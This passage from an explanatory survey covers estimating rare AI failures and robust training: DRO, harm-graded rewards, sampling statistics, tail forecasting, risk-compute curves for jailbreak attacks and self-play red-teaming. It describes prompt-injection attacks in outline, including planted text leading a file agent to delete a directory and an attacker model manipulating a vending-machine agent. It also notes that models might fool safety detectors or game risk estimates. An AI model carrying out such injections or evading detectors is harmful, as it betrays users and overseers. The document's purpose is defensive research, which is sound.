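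The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM became only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much worse. The flipping experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Removing the highest-loss records may also have removed correct but difficult ones, and Zhai and colleagues note that the procedure does not guarantee a clean separation.

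Their method, DORO, sorts each training batch by loss, ignores the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, hair colour in CelebA, and CivilComments, where a model must recognize toxic online comments. The table gives average test accuracy, then test accuracy for the worst group.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
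|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, though the confidence intervals overlap for both methods on CivilComments and for chi-square on CelebA. Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across passes through the data fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points. All these results depend on using group labels to choose the best model, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose it without them.

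DORO would help the Welsh and Irish speakers in the four-type example. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, it would remove all the mislabelled requests, and the tilt would then raise the share of the badly served languages to 13%. The destructive call would return to its original share of 0.10%.

If the developer corrected the loss so that it measured harm, the destructive calls would have the highest loss. A DORO filter that removes the 1% of examples with the highest loss would then discard all of these calls, which make up only 0.1% of the data, because it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from real catastrophes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO discarded 0.5% of each batch and fell when it discarded more, which suggests that the filter had begun to remove useful examples.

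The theory behind DORO also offers little protection for rare events. It limits the loss of the worst group to the larger of two quantities. One is three times the DORO objective, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma$ limits the typical size of the loss. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, $\sigma = 1$ and a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, this is about 300, far above any loss in the table.

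Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, trace the conflict to two traditions. Classical robust statistics reduces the influence of difficult examples because they may be errors, while work on fairness and worst-case performance increases it because they may matter most. Loss alone doesn't show which approach is right for a given example. A developer with 100,000 training examples could have people review the 1,000 with the highest loss, correct the wrong labels and keep the real failures. DRO would then no longer give extra weight to the labeling errors they corrected, but the reviewers would never see a catastrophic failure with a low loss, such as 0.3.

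### Replacing loss with harm

The most direct remedy is to tilt the data by harm instead of loss, as an attacker model does with its prompts. In the four-type table, tilting by harm at temperature 200 multiplies the destructive call's share by $e^5 \approx 148$ before rescaling and raises its weight from 0.1% to 13%. The mislabelled requests fall slightly, to 0.9%, because they harm nobody. The badly served languages also fall, from 4% to 3.5%, so a developer who also wants to help people who use those languages needs a second term in the objective or a separate group constraint.

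The temperature must suit the harm scale. The destructive call gets 96% of the weight at temperature 100 and practically all of it at temperature 1, the setting used earlier for loss. The agent would then train on almost nothing else and might learn to avoid every storage job.

A second approach limits how often violations may occur. If $v_j(\theta)$ is the rate of violations at severity level $j$ and $\tau_j$ is the highest rate the developer will accept, training solves

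$$\min_\theta \ \max_{\mu \ge 0} \ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, x)] + \sum_j \mu_j \big( v_j(\theta) - \tau_j \big).$$

The multiplier $\mu_j$ rises while the rate is above its limit and falls while it is below. Yuan and colleagues cite the 2023 method Safe RLHF as an example of handling safety with a constraint of this kind. The developer no longer has to decide how many misplaced files equal one lost backup, but must set a separate limit for each severity level. With a single limit on all violations, the agent could meet it by misplacing fewer files while still deleting backups. Very low limits are also hard to enforce. If the limit is one in a million, most training batches contain no severe violation, and the multiplier can rise only after one occurs.

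### Graded rewards in language models

Developers of language models have begun to build severity into the reward. In Yuan and colleagues' method, one model scores each response's helpfulness, $h$, and another scores its safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. A severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, and a mild or borderline one has a value between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ earns 0.45, while a polite refusal that offers useful alternatives might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ and earn 0.6.

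OpenAI graded the harm of unsafe responses separately, using a model without access to the company's content policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a matched pair that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers, who also worked without the policy, rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe after the new training. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the new training also rewarded helpful alternatives to refusal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading by severity.

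The product also has a minimum of zero. Every severe violation earns zero, whether it helps a teenager buy fireworks or a terrorist grow a pathogen, and so does a safe but completely useless reply. If the model commits a severe violation in one response out of 1,000, its average reward falls by at most 0.001, and making the other responses slightly more helpful would more than compensate. This kind of reward can make common failures milder, but it does almost nothing to discourage rare catastrophes.

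*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties that depend on the type of failure. A model interviews simulated patients, and another model grades the conversation. Good clinical work adds up to 3 points. Recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient subtracts 3.0 points, inventing facts and missing a warning sign each subtract 2.0, and treating a case as less urgent than it is (*under-triage*) subtracts 1.5. The eight possible failures form two groups, and only the largest penalty in each group counts, to avoid penalizing related mistakes twice. The total cannot fall below −6.

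In tests with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training reduced under-triage of acute risks from 30.5% to 12.9% and dangerous recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8%. The comparison was with the untrained model, so it does not show whether graded penalties work better than equal ones. The penalty for the worst failure is also only twice that for the mildest, whereas the harms in the four-type table differ by a factor of 1,000.

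Training may be difficult when weights differ greatly. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines rewards for harmless intent, consistency and usefulness, and reports that giving one reward four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final scores. Those weights apply to qualities of a response rather than degrees of harm, but a credible scale of harm would need ratios much larger than four.

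Some rewards don't distinguish mild harms from severe ones. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), every unsafe answer to an open-ended question gets −1, and safe answers get 1.25 or 2.5 depending on how friendly they are. Other rewards measure completeness or confidence instead of severity. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) rates responses from 1 to 5 by how completely they fulfil a harmful request, so a response that fully meets a request for a slur and one that fully meets a request for working malware both get a 5. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* uses the probability that a judge assigns to its verdict. A judge may assign 99% to the verdict that a mild insult breaks the rules and only 60% to the verdict that a subtle step in making a weapon does.

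Grading by severity can also let more attacks succeed if it makes developers more lenient towards lesser harms. *TRACE* (2026) edits a model's internal activations during generation to steer it away from harmful concepts, and compares edits scaled by harmfulness with edits of equal strength. On WildGuard, a set of safety test prompts, 41% of attacks produced a violation with scaled edits, compared with 17% with equal edits. But equal edits pushed 30 of 200 safe responses below a basic standard of text quality, compared with 10 for scaled edits. This method steers a finished model rather than training one, but a training penalty that is lenient towards mild violations could have the same effect.

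### Scales and judges

Any method that multiplies or exponentiates harm needs numerical harm scores, and small disagreements about them matter. If the company had scored the deletion of backups at 500 instead of 1,000, the deletion would get 1.2% of the weight instead of 13% under the tilt at temperature 200. A score of 2,000 would give it 96%. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much, because the harm depends on facts outside the transcript, such as whether the user's disk fails the next morning. Users who lose their files might also choose a higher score than the company that has to pay for the training.

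People can agree more easily on which of two harms is worse than on how much worse it is. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to identify the less severe of two violations, and finds that most of the model's improvement on this task comes from adding training examples that differ in severity. An ordering by severity is enough to sort violations into levels with separate limits, but an exponential tilt also requires a measure of how much worse one harm is than another.

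Schmidgall and colleagues' penalties show how debatable such numbers can be. An invented detail in a patient's record carries a larger penalty than under-triage, although sending a suicidal patient home may be fatal. A missed warning sign would raise the penalty for sending that patient home to 2.0, the same as for the invented detail. The developers may have had good reasons for these values, such as keeping training stable, but a method that protects against the worst case will reflect whatever priorities the values contain.

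A harm-based objective is also more vulnerable to the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly assigns a harm of 1,000 to one ordinary request in 200. These false alarms are nearly five times as common as the real destructive calls. Under the tilt at temperature 200, they get 38% of the weight and the real ones get 8%. The objective then emphasizes mislabelled harm instead of mislabelled answers, and the agent mostly learns to be cautious about harmless requests. Clear instructions can help, and *SAVeR²* reports that explicit grading guidelines made its judge more accurate. But at this ratio of harms, most of the extra weight would go to real catastrophes only if the judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary requests were below about one in 950.

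Missed violations cause the opposite problem. If the judge scores the deletions as harmless, their weight remains at 0.1%, and the method offers no more protection than ERM. Some failures are especially easy to miss because the response contains nothing harmful, so the judge can detect them only by comparing the response with what the model should have done. Schmidgall and colleagues found that their trained model still sometimes failed to ask the question that would have revealed a hidden crisis, or to refer a patient for urgent care.

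## What does a search that finds no violation show?

Suppose the company hires a red team to attack the file agent before release. The team has a reliable judge, spends a month trying to make the agent delete backups without confirmation, and never succeeds. The agent may be safe, or the team may have missed the requests that would make it fail. The search also doesn't give the company a failure rate, because adversarial search looks for examples of failure and doesn't estimate how often failures occur.

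Weak searches have misled developers before. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes how Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 recent language-model defences whose original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks, designed around each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A search that finds a violation can also be hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimization can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. It can also miss common ones, because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst case.

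### Three million clean trials

Random testing does give the company a number. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability that $n$ independent random requests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failure, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

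Even that limit is weak at the company's scale. At a million requests a month, a rate of one in a million means a 63% chance of at least one deletion in any given month. To be 95% confident that the chance of any deletion in a year was below 10%, the company would need about 340 million trials without a deletion, or 28 years of traffic.

A single failure among the $n$ trials raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. If the developers then retrain the agent, the count starts again from zero because the agent has changed. They also can't keep retraining until a version passes and then claim 95% confidence in the result. Suppose every version has a true failure rate of $3/n$. Each has a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes by luck is 51%.

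The limit also assumes that the judge detects every violation. If it detects only half of them, a clean run supports a limit of $6/n$.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution that the test requests came from. If the requests change after release, but no request becomes more than $r$ times as likely, the failure rate can rise at most $r$-fold. CVaR's uncertainty set contains exactly the shifts with $r$ up to $1/\alpha$, so $n$ clean trials limit the worst-case failure rate over that set to $3/(\alpha n)$. For example, if the Welsh share of requests rises from 2% to 50%, $r$ is 25, and three million clean trials still support a limit of 25 in a million. The trials give no limit for requests that the test distribution could never have produced, because no finite $r$ covers them.

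This calculation does not apply to the red team's failed attempts, because they are not random draws from users' requests. If the team made 10,000 independent attempts in the same way and all of them failed, the company could conclude that this way of attacking succeeds less than about three times in 10,000. That limit would not apply to users' requests or to attacks by a better team.

### Forecasting from near misses

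Plain testing records only whether each response was a violation, which discards information about near misses. Jones and colleagues recover some of it by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour being tested for. This is the failure probability $f_*(x)$ that Uesato and colleagues learned to predict from weaker agents. If a storage request makes the file agent delete backups once in 1,000 runs, a single test will almost certainly show no violation, but the elicitation probability is 0.001.

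If the $n$ queries after release have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues found that this could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce the behaviour.

Their forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is a reasonable guess at the highest value among $n$ queries. The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

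$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for a wide class of distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a score becomes a straight line at high scores:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution behind it. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives

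$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries thus shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The developers would probably have seen no failure in the test, but they can forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about 1.7% of the time.

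In the main experiments, a language model generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

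The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The absolute errors still averaged below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted the responses that contained a relevant keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

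They also tried using the forecasts to guide a search. A red team with a fixed computing budget had to choose between many queries from a model that uses little compute and fewer from one that uses more. Choosing by the forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, a small improvement over the 54% from always choosing the option that usually won. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

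The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. The method also assumes that the worst queries continue the trend in the ten highest scores. This is plausible when a thousand rewordings of a question each weaken the model's refusal a little. But a line fitted to those scores, like a tail fitted to financial losses, can't predict a different kind of failure, such as a one-in-a-million request on which the agent always deletes the backups.

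### Sampling from a less safe copy

Low elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. A response that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from a copy of the model made deliberately less safe, then correct for the difference to estimate the original model's probability.

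Let $p(o \mid x)$ be the probability that the original gives response $o$ to query $x$, and $q(o \mid x)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $V(x,o)$ be 1 if the judge rules that the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_k$ from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{q(o_i \mid x)}\, V(x, o_i).$$

This is *importance sampling*, with the same kind of weight that Taylor and Uesato and colleagues used for rare inputs, but applied to rare outputs. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 runs and the copy does so once in five, with each harmful response 2,000 times as likely under the copy. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful response. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimate of one in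 10,000.

This estimate, like Uesato and colleagues' guided estimates, is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every response that the original can. But it is often too low if the copy rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's probability of giving a harmful response comes from a type of answer that the copy gives only once in 10,000 runs. About 95% of the time, 500 samples contain no such answer, and the estimate is half what it should be. In the remaining cases, one such answer raises the estimate to more than ten times the true value. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original, partly by blending the two, and use a tenth of the queries to choose the version whose estimates should vary least.

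They tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Before estimating anything, they measured the share of queries that drew a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next token (*greedy* decoding), and the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. The table shows both.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
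|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that a model handles a query safely. But the second column does not measure how often the models cause harm, because a query that draws one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that draws a harmful answer every time.

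The judge's mistakes also add up over many samples. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each query is sampled 10,000 times, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of queries whose answers are all harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make errors. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B unless they were much more common on that model's answers.

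Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On StrongREJECT, 1,000 samples from the copy gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 from the original. The comparison cannot test the lowest estimates, because a response with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear in 10,000 plain samples.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective attacks. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Anyone who tests only one wording of each dangerous question could easily miss such an increase, even with thousands of samples.

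They then used estimates from 30% of the reworded queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the random split would have placed rewordings of the same question in both groups. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the effect of new kinds of question.

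For the file agent, this method suits a common storage request that occasionally leads to a deletion. The company already has the request and needs only to know how often the agent gets it wrong. The company would need access to the agent's weights and would have to extend the method to long sequences of actions, since Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models without extended reasoning. The method does not find new requests, so it gives no estimate for a request that nobody has thought of.

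### What an attack costs

A failure that is rare in ordinary use may be easy for an attacker to trigger. Red-teaming reports usually give the attack success rate after a fixed number of queries, as if every query took the same effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead judge a system by the effort needed to break it, an idea they borrow from computer security. They measure that effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and plot the share of successful attacks against the average number of FLOPs spent. This *risk-compute curve* shows the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate.

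The experiments used three kinds of attack to try to elicit 200 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, with at most ten queries each. One optimizes the prompt using the target model's gradients, one has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and one applies ready-made templates. The first number in each cell is the compute needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of FLOPs, and the second is the success rate after ten queries.

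| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 / 99% | 16 / 99% | 8 / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 / 73% | 39 / 97% | 23 / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never / 36% | 31 / 98% | 21 / 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 / 67% | 45 / 75% | 25 / 83% |

The two Qwen2.5 models are almost equally weak when judged by attack success after ten template queries. Attacking the larger one takes 2.8 times as much compute with templates and 20 times as much with gradients. An attacker with limited compute would use templates, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection.

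Much of that increase also comes from measuring effort in compute. Each step of the gradient attack runs the target model more than a hundred times, so it takes far more compute on a model about 15 times the size, even if the larger model resists no better. The larger model did resist somewhat better, as the fall from 99% to 73% shows.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. Under the rewriting attack, the original is more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained version is more robust at higher ones, so a test at any single budget would miss the reversal. Under the gradient attack, the safety-trained version did worse at every budget. The effort needed to attack it with templates also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A developer who reports only the average would hide the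 weakest category, which may also be the most dangerous.

The curves give only an upper bound on the compute an attack needs, because an untried attack may need less. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use attacks adapted to a particular defence, which had exposed weaknesses in the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues re-tested. An attacker can also save compute by developing prompts on a small model and using them on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, 15% of the attacks worked on Qwen3-8B, and the success rate levelled off as the budget grew. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and counted every violation equally, regardless of severity.

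### Estimating risk from the inside

All these methods run the model many times and look for failures. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to calculate the failure rate from the model's internal structure instead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

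Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three internal signals are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the signals are independent, developers would observe each one about 100 times in 10,000 runs but would almost certainly never see all three together. They could still estimate the rate of catastrophe by multiplying the three rates, which gives one in a million. But if the third signal is always active when the first two are, and those two are independent, the true rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A useful method therefore has to account for which signals depend on each other, including on inputs that no one has tried.

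The Alignment Research Center has focused since 2025 on outperforming random sampling, according to its *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers conjecture that for any quantity random sampling can estimate, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. After the experiments on small language models, the team turned to simpler networks with random parameters, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

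The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this approach significantly outperforms sampling for wide networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network made of successive layers. The method carries an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input.

A random network is a much easier case than a trained one, because training creates dependencies that a method for random parameters would miss. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as an unsolved problem and suggests that estimates for them will probably require access to the training process. Inputs are another difficulty, because the experiments used a distribution with an exact formula, whereas the file agent's developers know their users'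 requests only from examples.

Even a perfect estimate would depend on the catastrophe detector used as the judge. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Training against the estimate adds a similar risk, since the model may learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer. The plan therefore requires an estimator that is robust to such training.

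On small trained language models, the internal methods have a mixed record. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, searching for inputs did better than working from activations. Parulekar and Liu find that the ranking depends on how one scores mistakes. One common score, the Itakura–Saito loss, compares the true probability $p$ with the estimate $\hat p$ through

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

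An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero, which search gives whenever it finds no triggering input, has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by first adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but developers would not know those probabilities in practice.

Parulekar and Liu replace the score with one that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method, which divides the rare event into stages, beat the others on two of three small transformers and tied on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, Wu and Hilton's activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release an agent might prefer that bias, although an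 estimator that always overestimated would be useless for choosing between agents. The staged method also made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between their assumed distribution of activations and the real one.

### Existence, frequency and cost

If one unconfirmed deletion would delay the release, the company should use adversarial search, because a single verified example proves that the failure exists. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, it needs random trials or one of the estimation methods, along with a set of requests that resembles real traffic. Risk-compute curves are useful when someone might deliberately attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a shared document. They are of little use for assessing accidents, because a user who innocently asks for more disk space uses no compute to search for failures.

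A successful search can also make the rate much easier to estimate. Once the red team has found a request that triggers the failure, the company can write a few hundred variations, measure the elicitation probability of each, and check its logs to see how often similar requests occur. If they make up one request in 20,000 and the agent deletes backups on 2% of them, this failure alone accounts for one deletion per million requests. If the red team finds nothing, the company has no request to vary and still needs three million clean trials.

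## Does training against a learned attacker protect against failures it did not find?

If the red team finds a request that makes the file agent delete backups, the company can train the agent on it. But Redwood trained its classifier on thousands of attacks, and the classifier may mostly have learned to recognize the attackers' style. *Self-play red-teaming* replaces the human attackers with a model that trains alongside the defender. Each time the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker has to find another. The defender still learns only from attacks that the attacker finds, so the method protects against other failures only if what the defender learns generalizes to them.

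### How the training works

Most of this work concerns two threats. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that tries to override those of the people the model works for, often by hiding in something the model reads on the job, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, mainly on prompt injections. For the file agent, one round of that training would go like this:

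1. The training program picks a job, such as tidying a folder, and one place where the attacker may write, such as a single document in the folder. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. The program discards these practice runs.
3. Automatic checks examine the final version. An attack earns nothing if it changes something that a real outsider could not reach.
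4. The defender does the job with the planted text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carried out its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original job.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The checks are needed because attackers exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's exercises, a system message banned symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the reply as a violation. A defender trained on that case would learn to avoid Chinese. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

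*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains one language model as both attacker and defender and updates it on both sets of rewards at once. The attacker rewrites both harmless and harmful requests, and it also wins if the defender refuses a harmless one. One part of the defender's reward depends on whether its reply is harmful, and another on whether it was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth 1 or −1, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request or safely answering a harmless one, and −2 for giving harmful help in reply to a harmful request.

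*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, trains an attacker and a defender as separate models with GRPO. The attacker first trains alone, because a defender that faces only weak attacks wins too easily to learn much. The two models then take turns training for ten steps each, and half of every defender batch is harmless requests. Without the attacker's initial training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from an average of 21.8% to 32.1%, although the results varied widely between runs.

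### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much compute as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it could not test its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red was able to test its attacks and succeeded in far more scenarios. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

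GPT-Red's advantage was greatest on difficult tasks. In ten new data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then manipulated the real one into cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

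A defender learns little from even a strong attacker if it always attacks in the same way. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. OpenAI also found that when only the attacker was trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

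An attacker can settle on one narrow class of attacks even when the defender keeps learning. This often happened in OpenAI's preliminary runs of self-play with a single defender. Training the attacker against many defenders with different vulnerabilities worked better, because it had to find each one's weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

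Microsoft's attacker almost always put the harmful request into the same kind of fictional story. When the researchers added a bonus for less predictable wording, the attacks read somewhat differently but still relied on a narrow set of strategies, and their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second technique, which balances the updates that make wording more and less predictable, had little effect on variety or success rate. Microsoft attributes the lack of variety to the reward, which reinforces whatever framing works reliably and does not encourage the attacker to try others.

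All three attackers in that comparison trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the comparison does not show how much a defender that also learned would have helped. Microsoft suggests rewarding attackers directly for new strategies or training them against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did.

### New attacks and new domains

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2. The table gives OpenAI's main results for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did all the testing itself.

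| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a domain held out from training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

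The first row is the best evidence that the training carries over. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools. Resisting more than half of such attacks suggests that GPT-5.6 learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But between 11% and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the test. (Some of these may be grading errors, which OpenAI says prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.)

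The second row is not a fully independent test, because its attacker, GPT-Red, also supplied the training attacks. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. At 4%, 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. However, OpenAI notes that its test leaves out the safeguards around the model in its products, so real attacks should succeed less often.

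The human-written attacks came from people other than OpenAI's own attackers, but OpenAI only replayed them, so their writers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues' re-tests of published defences showed that adaptation matters a great deal.

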